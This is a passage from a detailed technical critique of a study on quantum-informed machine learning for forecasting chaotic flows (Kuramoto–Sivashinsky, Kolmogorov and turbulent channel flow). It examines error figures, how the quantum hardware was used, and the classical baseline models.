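where the upper sum runs over the N − m available pairs. It starts at 1 and falls towards zero as the system loses its memory. With the prior, the early part of this curve matched the simulation, while without the prior it showed weaker correlation. This may be another effect of the drift, because humps sliding past a fixed point make the velocity there change faster.

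Their last comparison plots the slope of u against its curvature. This is a useful test of spatial structure because slope and curvature depend on how neighbouring velocities differ, which a single-site histogram doesn't show. The QIML forecast matched the simulation well. However, the researchers describe this comparison only for the simulation and the network with the prior, so it doesn't show whether the prior was responsible for the match.

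### From 17.25% to "about 20%"

Both headline figures are reductions in MSE, and the typical error falls by less. If the MSE falls by a fraction f, its square root, the root-mean-square error (RMSE), falls by

1 − √(1 − f).

For small reductions, this is a little over half of f. Applied to the two headline figures and their margins, it gives:

| Quantity | Reduction in MSE | Reduction in RMSE | RMSE range implied by the margin |
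|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted fields, first 100 steps | 17.25% ± 5.25% | 9.0% | 6.2% to 12.0% |
| Energy spectrum | 29.36% ± 9.01% | 16.0% | 10.8% to 21.5% |

Reducing the typical error by 9% extends a chaotic forecast only slightly. While errors grow by a factor of e per Lyapunov time, the better forecast reaches any given error ln(1/0.91) ≈ 0.09 Lyapunov times later. The article gives only the percentage reductions for this system, not the errors themselves, so a reader can't tell how accurate the forecasts were before or after the improvement.

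In the abstract, Wang and colleagues call the 17.25% "predictive distribution accuracy", but it measures field error. They add to the confusion in the body of the article, where they give the figure just after comparing velocity distributions and present it as confirming the better "statistical fidelity". The only figure they give for the distribution itself is probably the approximate one for the tails.

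Wang and colleagues don't report a 20% improvement among the results in their article, and IQM doesn't name the system or the measure behind its "around a fifth". A 20% cut in MSE would make the typical error only 10.6% smaller. Reducing the typical error by 20% would require a 36% cut in MSE, well above the 22.5% at the top of the margin. The 20% figure also doesn't apply to all three systems, since the gains on Kolmogorov flow were smaller.

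### No quantum processor was involved

Wang and colleagues trained the Q-Prior for this equation entirely on an emulator, using the software packages PennyLane and Qiskit, so both headline percentages come from conventional computers alone. The researchers say they wanted to establish the method in a noise-free setting first, and that they saved their limited access to quantum hardware for the channel flow. An ordinary computer can easily emulate a circuit of only ten qubits.

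Much of the published description obscures this. The article's introduction describes the circuit as "trained once offline on quantum hardware", although two of the systems used an emulator. IQM goes further in the post that gives the improvement of around a fifth, writing that the article was "ultimately built on results from the 20-qubit IQM Garnet", its own processor. A reader would naturally conclude that the processor produced the improvement.

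The emulated result is still relevant to whether a distribution produced by a quantum circuit makes a good training target. But it provides no evidence that a real, noisy processor would do as well, or that this problem requires one.

The network without the Q-Prior had no statistical target of any kind, so the 17.25% measures the benefit of adding one. The test doesn't show that the target had to come from a quantum circuit, and an ordinary histogram of the training data might have worked equally well. Wang and colleagues report neither that comparison nor any DySLIM results for this equation.

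### What the margins establish

Wang and colleagues do not say what the ± values represent or how many runs they cover. If 5.25 points is the standard deviation across the 120 test trajectories, nearly every forecast improved, and the uncertainty in the average is about half a point. If it is the standard error of the average, the improvement is 3.3 standard errors from zero, which would rarely happen by chance. Either way, the particular QIML network they tested was very probably more accurate than the one they compared it with.

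It is less certain that the advantage would reappear if the researchers retrained both networks. Training starts from random parameter values, so two networks with the same design usually end up with somewhat different errors. If the researchers trained only one network of each kind, part of the 17.25% could come from lucky starting values, and testing on more trajectories would not reveal this. They also chose the weights of the two statistical penalties by experiment, which gave them extra settings to tune in the QIML network.

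Wang and colleagues describe repeated runs only for the circuits. In a passage of the supplement about training on IQM's hardware, they report that the MMD varied by less than 5% across five random seeds. This suggests that the circuits learn much the same distribution each time, but it doesn't show how much the forecasts vary. The researchers also found that reducing the number of measurements from 20,000 to 8,000 changed the final model's performance by less than 5%, but they do not name the flow or the measure of performance. They give no margin of error for the hundredfold improvement in the tails.

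Training perhaps ten pairs of networks from different random seeds would largely settle the matter. The data and code are public, and the test doesn't require a quantum computer. Wang and colleagues warn in the README that users must first correct a mismatch between two folder names and supply their own path to the Q-Prior file.

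## Two-dimensional Kolmogorov flow: a smaller gain

The Q-Prior reduced the field error by 17.25% on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, but by only 6.57% on Kolmogorov flow, the first fluid in the article. Wang and colleagues again compared the Koopman predictor with the same model trained without the prior. They report no neural-operator results for this flow, although they acknowledge that neural operators already do well on it.

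### A fluid pushed in stripes

The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov proposed this flow in the late 1950s as a simple setting for studying how turbulence begins. The fluid fills a flat square whose opposite edges join up. A steady force pushes it to the right in some horizontal bands and to the left in the bands between them. The fluid obeys the incompressible Navier–Stokes equations,

∂**u**/∂t + (**u**·∇)**u** = −∇p + ν∇²**u** + **F**, ∇·**u** = 0,

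where **u** = (u, v) is the velocity, p is the pressure and ν is the viscosity. The term (**u**·∇)**u** describes how the fluid carries its own motion along, and the viscous term ν∇²**u** evens out differences in velocity between neighbouring parts. The second equation means that as much fluid enters any small region as leaves it, and the pressure adjusts to keep this true. The force is **F** = (F₀ sin(ky), 0), so it acts along x and varies only with y.

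These equations have a simple exact solution:

u = (F₀/νk²) sin(ky), v = 0.

The fluid moves in straight stripes, and friction balances the driving force everywhere. Whether the stripes last depends on the Reynolds number, Re = UL/ν, where U is a typical speed, L a typical length and ν the kinematic viscosity. At a low Reynolds number, viscosity damps any wobble in the stripes. At 1,000, the value in this test, wobbles grow and the stripes break up into vortices. The striped pattern is then clear only in the time-averaged flow.

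Vortices in two dimensions tend to merge into larger ones, whereas turbulence in three dimensions mostly passes energy down to smaller ones. A good result on two-dimensional Kolmogorov flow is therefore only partial evidence of how the model would perform on three-dimensional flows.

### The data and the networks

The supplement to the preprint, first posted as *Quantum-Informed Machine Learning for Chaotic Systems* (Wang, Xue and Coveney, 2025), describes a dataset of 40 simulated trajectories, each with 320 snapshots on a 256-by-256 grid. The networks worked on a 64-by-64 grid, which has one-sixteenth as many values and can't represent the finest detail. The supplement doesn't explain how the researchers reduced the grid, and it gives no values for F₀ or k.

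The predictor's input has one number per grid point, the velocity u along the direction of the force. It omits the other component, v, but the second Navier–Stokes equation, ∂v/∂y = −∂u/∂x, determines v from u except for a part that doesn't change with y. The next frame depends on that part and on the detail lost from the finer grid. Even an ideal network would therefore make some error at each step that no statistical penalty could remove, which may be one reason for the smaller gain.

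The researchers trained the Q-Prior's circuits on an emulator, so this test didn't involve a quantum processor either. Each circuit had ten qubits and six layers, which gives 3 × 10 × 6 = 180 adjustable angles. However, the README's example uses fifteen qubits, which would give 270 angles at the same depth, and the network script described there loads a prior file labelled "15". It isn't clear which size produced the published figures. Both networks trained for 500 epochs.

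### The measured improvements

Wang and colleagues give three percentages for this flow, all of them reductions in mean squared error. As before, the typical error (RMSE) falls by about half as much:

| Quantity | Reduction in MSE | Reduction in RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted fields, first 100 steps | 6.57% ± 3.68% | 3.3% |
| The same, where \|u\| is below 2 | 10.39% ± 4.23% | 5.3% |
| Energy spectrum | 14.16% (no margin given) | 7.3% |

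The margin on the first figure is more than half the figure. If it is a standard error, the improvement is 1.8 standard errors from zero, and chance alone would produce a difference that large in either direction about 7% of the time. If it is the spread across test trajectories, the evidence is stronger. With four test trajectories (a tenth of 40), the uncertainty in their average would be about 1.8 percentage points, though four is still a small sample.

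The typical error fell by only 3.3%, and other sources of variation could be as large. The researchers dismiss a 5% difference as negligible when they take fewer measurements of the circuit, and retraining both networks might shift the result by a similar amount.

The second row of the table also implies something about the fast-moving fluid. Suppose that both field percentages measure the same kind of error, and that a share s of the unguided network's squared error comes from places where |u| is below 2. If r is the percentage reduction everywhere else, then

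10.39s + r(1 − s) = 6.57.

If half the error comes from the slow regions, r is 2.8%. If 63% does, r is zero, and if more than 63% does, the prior made the forecast worse where the fluid moves fast. The article doesn't give s, but the improvement in the fast regions must be smaller than 6.57%. This is the reverse of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky test, where the most striking gain was at extreme velocities.

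### The velocity distribution and the spectrum

Both networks still got the velocity distribution wrong. The simulated distribution has a sharp peak and heavy tails, but both forecasts put too little probability at the peak and spread the velocities too widely. The forecast with the prior came closer. Wang and colleagues don't give a separate percentage for this comparison.

The remaining error is surprising because a histogram of velocities is what the Q-Prior most probably supplies. One likely cause is that the penalty applies only to single steps, while the researchers measured the distribution over a 1,000-step rollout. The weights on the penalty terms may also have been too small to overcome the reconstruction term. Wang and colleagues don't separate these possibilities. Comparing the histogram after one step with the histogram after 1,000 would be a direct check.

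Without the prior, the forecast's spectrum also showed too much energy at large and intermediate scales, and the prior reduced the excess. This improvement isn't fully independent of the one in the distribution, since velocities that are spread too widely also carry too much energy.

The maps of the time-averaged flow show more of the spatial structure. The simulation's average has clear stripes. The model's stripes were broken up and noisy without the prior and more regular with it. The network must have learned where the stripes are from the simulated frames, and the prior probably helped by limiting the errors that blurred them.

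### How far ahead the forecasts go

Wang and colleagues equate one Lyapunov time with 500 steps, so the 100 steps behind the 6.57% cover only 0.2 Lyapunov times. Over that span, chaos multiplies a small error by e^0.2, or 1.22. If the network made an error of the same size and direction at every step, the total after 100 steps would be about 111 times the single-step error, compared with 100 times without chaos. Nearly all of the measured error therefore comes from the network's own mistakes, so the percentage mainly measures short-range accuracy.

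The practical gain over this range is small. Under the same assumption, the network with the prior reaches the same error at step 103 as the network without it reaches at step 100. If the mistakes at different steps are random and independent, the network with the prior reaches that error at about step 106.

The full rollout of 1,000 steps covers two Lyapunov times, over which chaos multiplies a small error by e², or 7.4. An initial error of 1% would grow to only 7.4% from chaos alone, but the network's own errors also accumulate. The researchers therefore had good reason to judge the long rollout by its statistics, though they could also have plotted the field error at every step to show when each network's forecast diverged from the simulation.

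The case for better long-range forecasts therefore depends on the distribution, the spectrum and the autocorrelation. The first two would look plausible even if a forecast got stuck on one realistic snapshot and repeated it 1,000 times. Only the autocorrelation measures how the flow changes over time, and it would fall much too slowly in a forecast that had nearly stopped moving.

To compare the autocorrelation curves, Wang and colleagues use the relative error

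E_r = ‖C_true − C_pred‖ / ‖C_true‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares over the delays. If the true values at three delays are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the predicted ones are 1, 0.4 and 0.1, then E_r is 0.141/1.118, or about 13%. The researchers calculated the autocorrelation at 100 randomly chosen points. Both networks reproduced the general loss of memory, and the network with the prior had the lower error over the whole range.

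This is probably the best evidence in the test that the prior improves how the flow moves as well as how it looks, because a velocity histogram contains no information about timing. But the published error curve comes from a single validation trajectory, and the article gives no number for the size of the improvement. Results from all the test trajectories would show whether the improvement is typical.

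Two Lyapunov times is also rather short for measuring long-run statistics. The force is the same at every x, so a true long-run average can vary only with y, and any variation with x in the averaged maps would mean that the average had not converged. The prior may also come from too short a sample. In their storage calculation, Wang and colleagues count 320 trained circuits, one for each snapshot of a single trajectory. If those were all the circuits they used, the prior summarised only 0.64 Lyapunov times of one simulation, which is a very small sample of the invariant measure. Pooling all 40 trajectories would give a much better estimate.

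### Two inconsistencies in the published details

A trajectory of 320 snapshots is too short to check every part of a 1,000-step forecast. This matters little for the distribution and the spectrum, because the researchers could compare the rollout with statistics from any simulated frames. It matters more for the autocorrelation, because a series of 320 frames has no two frames more than 319 steps apart, yet the article reports errors for a 1,000-step rollout.

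The researchers may have had longer simulations than the supplement lists. The data file in the README has "120seed" in its name, which suggests there were 120 trajectories instead of 40 but isn't evidence that they were longer. Wang and colleagues give the dataset's size as 400 megabytes, which supports the supplement, since 40 trajectories of 320 snapshots on the 64-by-64 grid would take up 419 megabytes in double precision. The researchers may instead have joined the four test trajectories end to end, making 1,280 frames, but the flow would then jump abruptly at each join, which would distort the autocorrelation. The dimensions of the public data file would show how many trajectories there are and how long each one is.

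The other inconsistency concerns the Lyapunov time. The article describes a sequence of example snapshots as a 20-step rollout, but the caption puts the last one at 0.20 Lyapunov times. With a Lyapunov time of 500 steps, 20 steps would be 0.04 Lyapunov times. The preprint has the same mismatch.

The simplest explanation is that the snapshots cover 100 steps. They would then be 20 steps apart, and every value in the caption would agree with the stated Lyapunov time. This would also make it easier to understand the pictures, which show the vortices decaying into disorder without the prior. A network that lost them within 20 steps would be making very large errors at each step.

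If the rollout was 20 steps long and the caption is right, the Lyapunov time is 100 steps. The 6.57% would then cover one Lyapunov time and the long rollout would cover ten, making both results more impressive. Wang and colleagues take the 500-step value from a 2021 study by Dmitrii Kochkov and colleagues, and they don't state the time between their own snapshots. A Lyapunov time counted in steps depends on that interval, so the value carries over only if the snapshots in both datasets are equally far apart in time. Running two simulations from almost identical starting states and measuring how quickly they separate would give the value directly.

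## Turbulent channel flow: the stability result and the quantum processor

The claim of long-term stability depends mainly on the third test, turbulent flow through a channel. Without the Q-Prior, the network's forecasts were somewhat less accurate in the first two tests, but in the channel test its forecast almost stopped changing over time.

Wang and colleagues present maps and curves for this flow, which was the only experiment to use quantum hardware, but they give no percentage improvement.

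### A slice with no equation of its own

The fluid flows between two parallel walls, and its speed drops to zero at the walls. A uniform force drives it along the channel in the x direction. The y direction runs from wall to wall, and z is perpendicular to both. The simulation used a grid of 1,024 × 192 × 192 points, about 38 million in all. Fluid that left through an open side came back in on the opposite side.

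The friction Reynolds number describes how turbulent such a flow is:

Re_τ = u_τ h/ν,

where h is half the distance between the walls, ν is the kinematic viscosity and u_τ is the friction velocity, a speed calculated from the drag on the walls. Researchers measure distances from the wall in units of ν/u_τ, called wall units. A value of 180, as in this test, means that the middle of the channel is 180 wall units from either wall. This is fairly mild turbulence. The published reference data that Wang and colleagues used to check their simulation date from 1999 and go up to 590.

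The researchers used the lattice Boltzmann method, which does not solve the Navier–Stokes equations directly. It follows populations of imaginary particles that hop between grid points in a few fixed directions. At each step, the population fᵢ moves along its direction **c**ᵢ and relaxes towards a local equilibrium:

fᵢ(**x** + **c**ᵢΔt, t + Δt) = fᵢ(**x**, t) − [fᵢ(**x**, t) − fᵢᵉ(**x**, t)]/T + Fᵢ(**x**, t).

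Here fᵢᵉ is the equilibrium population, T is a relaxation time that sets the viscosity, and Fᵢ represents the driving force. The sum of the populations at a point gives the fluid's density, and the sum weighted by their velocities gives its momentum. An extra viscosity accounts for the effect of eddies too small for the grid. The average speeds and the size of the fluctuations agreed well with the 1999 data.

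The researchers triggered the turbulence by placing a solid block in the flow for the first half of the start-up period and then removing it. Once the turbulence had developed, they recorded a slice halfway along the channel for 100 turnover times (a turnover time is roughly how long a large eddy takes to turn once). The supplement lists 595 snapshots of 192 by 192 points, which the researchers reduced to 64 by 64 for the networks. On the smaller grid, neighbouring points are 5.6 wall units apart. The fluctuations are strongest about 15 wall units from the wall, which is only about three grid points away from it.

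The slice has no equation of its own because the Navier–Stokes equations depend on how the velocity changes along x, which a single slice doesn't show. New fluid keeps arriving from upstream with eddies that appeared in no earlier snapshot. The network also receives only one of the three velocity components. Its input was incomplete for Kolmogorov flow too, but here it lacks much of the information that determines the next frame.

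The model is intended to supply inflow for larger simulations. A large simulation of turbulence needs realistic turbulent fluid to enter at its upstream end, and engineers often run a separate channel simulation to supply it. The incoming eddies don't have to match any particular real ones as long as their statistics are right. Wang and colleagues present the model's output as an inflow of this kind, but they report no larger simulation that used it. Such a simulation would also need the other two velocity components and probably a finer grid.

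### The forecast that stopped moving

Wang and colleagues compared the simulation with 1,000-step rollouts from three networks: one without a prior, one trained with an emulated Q-Prior, and one whose Q-Prior came from the quantum processor.

The clearest difference was in turbulent kinetic energy, which measures how much the velocity at a point varies over time. For one velocity component it is

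k = ½⟨(u − ⟨u⟩)²⟩,

where the angle brackets mean an average over time. If the velocity at a point alternates between 9 and 11, k is 0.5. If it stays at 11, k is zero. The simulation had high values near the walls. Without the prior, the values were close to zero everywhere, which the researchers describe as "an almost static prediction over time". With either prior, the map closely resembled the simulation's.

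This is good evidence that the QIML forecasts kept changing, since a forecast that repeated one snapshot would have no turbulent kinetic energy. It is less clear whether the eddies changed at the right speed, because the researchers compared autocorrelations for the other two systems but not for this one. That timing matters for an inflow.

The other comparisons are less decisive. The unguided network's time-averaged velocity map contained small-scale noise. Its frames were nearly identical, which is why its turbulent energy vanished and probably also why averaging 1,000 of them did not smooth out the noise. Its spectrum was also wrong at high wavenumbers. Both priors brought the map and the spectrum much closer to the simulation.

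All three networks passed the remaining test, the average velocity at each distance from the wall. If u⁺ is the velocity divided by u_τ and y⁺ is the distance in wall units, turbulent flows away from the wall approximately follow the logarithmic law

u⁺ = (1/0.41) ln y⁺ + 5.

A static picture of the average flow follows this law as well as a forecast with evolving turbulence does, so agreement with the law is weak evidence of stability. IQM slightly overstates the result when it writes that the classical AI "failed entirely" without the Q-Prior, because the network lost the turbulence but kept the average flow.

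The 1,000-step rollouts were long for this flow, covering about 168 turnover times if the 595 snapshots are evenly spaced over the 100 turnover times. Keeping the turbulence realistic for that long is a harder test of stability than the Kolmogorov rollout, which lasted two Lyapunov times.

The dataset, however, is small. About 60 of the 595 snapshots, a tenth, are used for testing. The 476 or so used for training contain about 1.95 million velocities, fewer than half the network's 4.5 million parameters. A network of that size could memorise stretches of the training data and replay them, which would give excellent statistics. The unguided network could have done the same but still froze, so memorisation can't fully explain the difference. Comparing each frame of the QIML rollout with its nearest match in the training set would show whether memorisation plays any part.

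### Why a forecast can freeze

Wang and colleagues attribute the unguided network's failure to accumulated errors. A simplified calculation suggests that a more specific cause is the blurring that squared error tends to produce.

Let x be the difference between the velocity at some point and its average there. Scale x so that its variance is 1, and let ρ be its correlation from one frame to the next. If the network predicts that the next value will be ax, the expected squared error is

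1 − 2aρ + a².

The error is smallest when a = ρ. With a correlation of 0.95, the best single-step prediction shrinks the fluctuation by 5% and has an error of 0.0975. After 100 such steps, only 0.6% of the fluctuation remains.

Keeping the fluctuation at full strength (a = 1) gives a squared error of 0.1, only 2.6% higher than that of the fading forecast, so even a fairly weak penalty on the velocity histogram could make the full-strength forecast score better. The calculation could also explain why the collapse happened in this flow, where so much of the next frame depends on fluid outside the network's input.

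The researchers haven't tested this explanation. One test would be to measure how much the unguided network shrinks the fluctuations in a single step from a correct frame. If the explanation is right, the fluctuations should shrink from the first step, before any errors have accumulated.

### The emulated prior and the hardware prior

In the supplement's comparison, the normalised velocity error peaked above 10% without a prior and was below 4% in most of the slice with the emulated prior. With the hardware prior, the errors were even smaller and varied more smoothly across the slice.

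These errors probably refer to the time-averaged flow, although Wang and colleagues don't specify this. The ratio of the two Reynolds numbers they give for the channel, 3,250 and 180, implies a typical flow speed of about 18 u_τ. In standard simulations of this flow, the velocity along the channel fluctuates by about 0.8 u_τ in the middle to 2.7 u_τ near the walls, or 4% to 15% of that speed. Two unrelated snapshots would differ by about 1.4 times as much. A long forecast could hardly have errors below 4% across most of the slice unless the researchers had averaged over time first.

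The velocity distribution gave the opposite ranking. Without a prior, the network predicted the wrong position and height for the distribution's main peak. With the emulated prior, the distribution matched the simulation nearly perfectly. With the hardware prior, the peak was too low and slightly displaced, though still much closer to the simulation than without a prior.

| | Emulated prior | Hardware prior |
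|---|---|---|
| Qubits | 15 | 10 |
| Adjustable angles | about 300 | about 240 |
| Velocity error | mostly below 4% | smaller and smoother |
| Peak of the velocity distribution | nearly perfect | too low, slightly displaced |

The circuits had different sizes and the hardware prior used a coarser histogram, so this isn't a clean comparison between a processor and an emulator. (The main text gives 15 qubits and 240 angles for this flow, which seems to combine the two circuits.) Any of these differences, or the random starting values of the two forecasting networks, could have affected the errors. Wang and colleagues suggest that the smoother errors indicate "enhanced generalization and stability", but they give no margins or repeated runs for these maps. A fairer test would emulate the same ten-qubit circuit with and without noise, and train several networks on each result.

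The comparison shows that the method tolerates an imperfect prior, since the forecast stayed turbulent even though the hardware's histogram was noticeably wrong. The emulated prior also prevented the collapse without a quantum processor, so the stability result doesn't depend on one.

### The run on IQM's processors

The team used the hardware through IQM's cloud service and began with the 16-qubit Sirius chip, where training converged poorly. They then moved to the 20-qubit Garnet chip, using ten of its qubits, and cut the histogram from 1,024 bins to 256. The results improved, but the researchers describe the two changes together, so it is hard to say how much each one helped.

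The specifications suggest that the change of chip mattered. The median fidelity of the entangling controlled-Z gates is 98.27% on Sirius and 99.29% on Garnet. A circuit with 240 angles, three per qubit in each layer, has eight layers. If each layer links the ten qubits in a line, it has nine controlled-Z gates, which makes 72 in total. The chance that all 72 work correctly is then roughly

0.9827⁷² = 28% on Sirius, and 0.9929⁷² = 60% on Garnet.

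Sirius would do worse than this in practice, because its layout limits which qubits can interact directly. Garnet's qubits, however, keep their quantum phase for a shorter time than those on Sirius. The comparison fits what Coveney told the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre, that measurement precision and two-qubit gate fidelity matter more for QIML than the number of qubits.

Gate errors are also a likely cause of the low peak in the hardware result. If 60% of runs are free of errors and the rest return completely random bit strings, a circuit that should produce a four-bin histogram of (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1) would instead produce (0.16, 0.34, 0.34, 0.16), with a lower peak and more frequent extremes. Training on the processor itself can compensate for some of this, because the optimiser adjusts the angles based on the noisy output. Any remaining distortion would push the forecasting network towards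 too much variation, which is fairly harmless when the danger is a forecast with no variation.

In their follow-up paper, Wang and colleagues measured such losses directly, using a ten-qubit circuit of depth five trained on weather data. The correlation between two locations was 0.963 in the noise-free simulation and 0.66 ± 0.088 on Garnet, about 69% of the noise-free value. The same rough calculation for five layers gives 73%. A single-site prior, like the one for the channel flow, contains no correlations between locations for noise to weaken.

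Errors also occur when the processor reads out the qubits. If it reads a 1 as 0 in 3% of cases and a 0 as 1 in 1% of cases, a true probability of 0.4 for reading 1 becomes

0.4 × 0.97 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.394.

Someone who knows the two error rates can work backwards to 0.4. For ten qubits, the full table of possible misreadings has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns. The team used a tool called M3, which corrects the misreadings without inverting the whole table.

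Wang and colleagues also averaged repeated measurements and discarded rounds in which unusually many results were all zeros or all ones. They attribute such rounds to temporary faults in the processor. Discarding them is reasonable because the choice doesn't depend on how good the resulting forecast is, but the researchers don't report how many rounds they discarded, so readers can't tell how reliably the processor worked.

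The choice of optimiser, the routine that adjusts the circuit's angles, also made a difference. Adam and COBYLA, two common optimisers, gave noisy distributions on the hardware. L-BFGS combined with M3 worked much better, but this comparison, too, changes two things at once, the optimiser and the use of M3.

Training took 50 rounds of 20,000 measurements, or shots, each. Wang and colleagues report that cutting the shots to 8,000 changed performance by less than 5%. This probably refers to the channel flow, since it appears in their passage on hardware. The result is believable because the histogram is coarser. With 256 bins, 8,000 shots put about 31 in each bin on average, compared with about 20 for 20,000 shots and 1,024 bins.

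However, the supplement is inconsistent about whether coarser histograms help. The researchers describe the cut to 256 bins as a remedy for noise, but then write that higher-resolution distributions were more robust against noise and that low-resolution ones tended to collapse. Both claims could be true in different ranges, but the researchers don't give the resolutions at which they saw these effects.

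The reported total quantum runtime is under 11 hours. Fifty rounds of 20,000 shots make a million shots for one circuit, if the optimiser needs only one evaluation per round. The storage calculation assumes a separate circuit for each of the 595 snapshots, and training all of them in 11 hours would leave 67 microseconds per shot. An excited qubit on Garnet takes about 39 microseconds to lose most of its energy, and a processor that resets its qubits by waiting must wait several times that long between shots. L-BFGS also needs extra evaluations to determine how to adjust the angles. The 11 hours therefore probably cover one circuit, or at most a modest number, rather than all 595.

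### The re-test in the follow-up paper

In the June follow-up's channel-flow experiment, Wang and colleagues compared a network with no prior, one with a single-site prior, and one with a prior that also covers pairs of points eight grid points apart. The network without a prior collapsed, as one had in the April article. This makes it less likely that the earlier collapse was an accident of one training run, although the same team did both experiments with the same type of network.

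The setup may have differed. The researchers describe pairs of points separated along the direction of flow, which a slice at a fixed position along the channel can't contain, so they may have used a different plane. They also say the priors constrained the statistics of rolled-out fields, whereas the April algorithm constrained only single steps.

The follow-up gives error figures for this flow that the April article lacks. The error in the logarithm of the energy spectrum fell from 0.20 without a prior to 0.05 with the single-site and pairwise prior. If these are base-10 logarithms, the typical error in the energy at a given scale fell from a factor of 1.58 to 1.12. Because it uses logarithms, this measure is better evidence about fine detail than the spectrum figures for the other two systems.

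The forecast's distribution of speeds also improved. Its Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance from the simulation, which is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, fell from 0.06 to 0.003. Even 0.06 is surprisingly low for a forecast that had lost its turbulence. It means that if 50% of the simulated speeds were below some value, between 44% and 56% of the collapsed forecast's speeds were below it too. This is probably because much of the variation in speed across a channel comes from the contrast between slow fluid near the walls and fast fluid in the middle, which a smooth flow also has. Although turbulence changes the overall histogram only slightly, a penalty based on that histogram was enough to restore the turbulence.

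One-step agreement reached 89.5% with the single-site prior and 93.4% with pairwise statistics added, both during the same training run. That run started at 81.1% from a saved network that already had the single-site prior, so none of these figures comes from the network without a prior.

The researchers report that the network had converged at 89.5%. If so, further training alone would have added little, which supports crediting the last 3.9 points to the pairwise statistics. But adding a new penalty can also free a stuck network, whatever the penalty contains. To separate these effects, the researchers could continue the single-site run for the same number of epochs and do another run with a deliberately uninformative second penalty.

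They then added statistics for four, six and eight points, based on the direction of the velocity at each one. For directions θ₁ to θ₄, the four-point statistic is the average of

exp[i(θ₁ + θ₂ − θ₃ − θ₄)].

Its size is 1 if the directions always keep the same relationship and close to 0 if they are unrelated. In the simulation it was 0.882 for four points, 0.650 for six and 0.425 for eight. Shuffling the directions between snapshots or places would destroy such relationships, and the values fell to between 0.005 and 0.008 in the researchers' scrambled control. Turbulent channel flow therefore contains strong relationships among many points at once.

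The higher-order statistics brought almost no improvement to the forecasting network. Three runs with them reached 93.6%, 94.6% and 92.7%. The average of 93.63%, with a standard deviation of 0.95 points, is about 0.2 points above the pairwise result, well within the spread between runs. Six-point statistics sometimes made the predictions slightly worse. These forecasting experiments used simulated circuits, so the April run on Garnet remains the only channel-flow forecast guided by a prior trained on a quantum processor.

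This result further weakens the April article's hypothesis that a quantum prior helps by capturing complex correlations across the whole flow. The only sizeable gain beyond the single-site prior came from pairs of points eight grid points apart, an eighth of the width of a 64-point slice. Wang and colleagues conclude that the statistics useful for stabilising the forecast are low-order. They suggest that higher orders might matter more for extreme events and rare transitions, which these experiments did not test.

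## The classical models used for comparison

Apart from QIML's own network without the Q-Prior, Wang and colleagues report results from classical models only for the channel flow. They tested two neural operators and a version of the Koopman predictor whose statistical target, the C-Prior, came from a classical generative network instead of a quantum circuit. Every model trained on the same snapshots and ran the same kind of one-step rollout.

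| Model | Parameters in the forecasting network | Parameters in the prior |
|---|---|---|
| QIML | 4,534,872 | under 300 |
| Koopman predictor without a prior | 4,534,872 | none |
| Koopman predictor with a C-Prior | 4,534,872 | 124,418 (300 in a version that failed) |
| Fourier neural operator (FNO) | 35,971,333 | none |
| Markov neural operator (MNO) | 45,823,681 | none |

In their introduction, Wang and colleagues write that QIML outperforms all these baselines with "orders of magnitude fewer trainable parameters". That is true only if the Q-Prior is counted alone. The complete model is eight to ten times smaller than the neural operators, and it is slightly larger than the Koopman predictor without a prior. The C-Prior has more than 400 times as many parameters as the Q-Prior, but the complete model trained with it is less than 3% larger than the one trained with the Q-Prior.

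### The Koopman predictor without a prior

The unguided predictor closely resembles the Poincaré Flow Neural Network (PFNN), which another UCL group had published a year earlier in *Learning Chaos in a Linear Way* (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2025). The two have the same arrangement of encoder, matrix and decoder. Xiao Xue co-wrote both papers, and Wang and colleagues cite the earlier one for their unitarity constraint.

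PFNN models a chaotic system's behaviour in two phases. A system that loses energy first approaches its attractor, then moves around on it indefinitely. For the first phase, PFNN learns a matrix that should never increase the norm of the encoded state. For the second, it learns a nearly unitary matrix and is also trained to recover the previous state using the matrix's transpose. UCL's channel-flow predictor has a similar "backward component", although its published loss contains no backward term.

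PFNN's accuracy depends strongly on the weight given to its unitarity penalty. Cheng and colleagues measured the KL divergence between PFNN's long-run distribution and the true one on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. It was 137 without the penalty, 6.6 with a weight of 0.5, and 48 with a weight of 1. The typical error over 100 steps was 41% lower with a weight of 0.5 than without the penalty, but with a weight of 1 it was almost the same as without it.

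Wang and colleagues give their unitarity penalty a weight of 1. That may suit their loss, which differs from PFNN's in other ways, but they describe no tuning of the weight for the baseline. Adjusting this weight alone changed PFNN's 100-step error far more than the Q-Prior changed UCL's, where the typical error fell by about 9% on the same equation. Better tuning of the baseline could therefore remove some of QIML's measured advantage.

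### The two neural operators

A Fourier neural operator works on the waves that make up a field. Shifting a pattern by a distance d multiplies each of its waves by e^(−ikd), where k is the wavenumber. Because the operator multiplies waves by learned factors, it can move a pattern across the whole grid in one layer, whereas a network that combines neighbouring points may need many layers.

UCL's FNO expands the single velocity at each grid point into 128 channels, applies four Fourier layers, and reduces the channels to one velocity again. Each layer calculates

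X_new = σ(S(X) + P(X) + X).

The operation S breaks the field into waves, multiplies the low-frequency waves by learned weights and converts the result back into a field. P mixes the 128 channels at each grid point separately, and σ is a nonlinear function that also acts on one point at a time. S keeps 32 of the 64 frequencies in each direction, so the finest detail depends on P and σ.

Nearly all the parameters are wave weights. The waves of a real-valued field come in mirror-image pairs, so 32 × 17 frequencies are enough. Four layers therefore need 128 × 128 × 32 × 17 × 4 weights, or about 35.7 million. This almost equals the reported total, which suggests that the compression scheme described in the supplement reduced the number of parameters very little.

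The Fourier transform also treats opposite edges of the grid as joined. This suits the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky loop and the Kolmogorov square, but a channel has walls. The fluid's speed is zero at both walls, so it stays continuous where they are joined, but with a sharp kink that takes many fine waves to reproduce. An FNO is therefore less suited to the channel than to the other two systems.

Li, Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues, in *Learning Dissipative Dynamics in Chaotic Systems*, developed the Markov neural operator for chaotic systems that lose energy. UCL's version has Fourier layers like the FNO's and adds a safeguard against forecasts that grow without limit. If x is the current state and f(x) is the network's prediction, the model outputs

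ρ f(x) + (1 − ρ) 0.8x.

The factor ρ is close to 1 when the state is of ordinary size and falls towards 0 when the state is unusually large. A state far outside the normal range therefore shrinks by about 20% per step, and ten steps reduce it to 11% of its original size. Training includes artificial states from a spherical shell so that the model learns to handle a wide range of energies.

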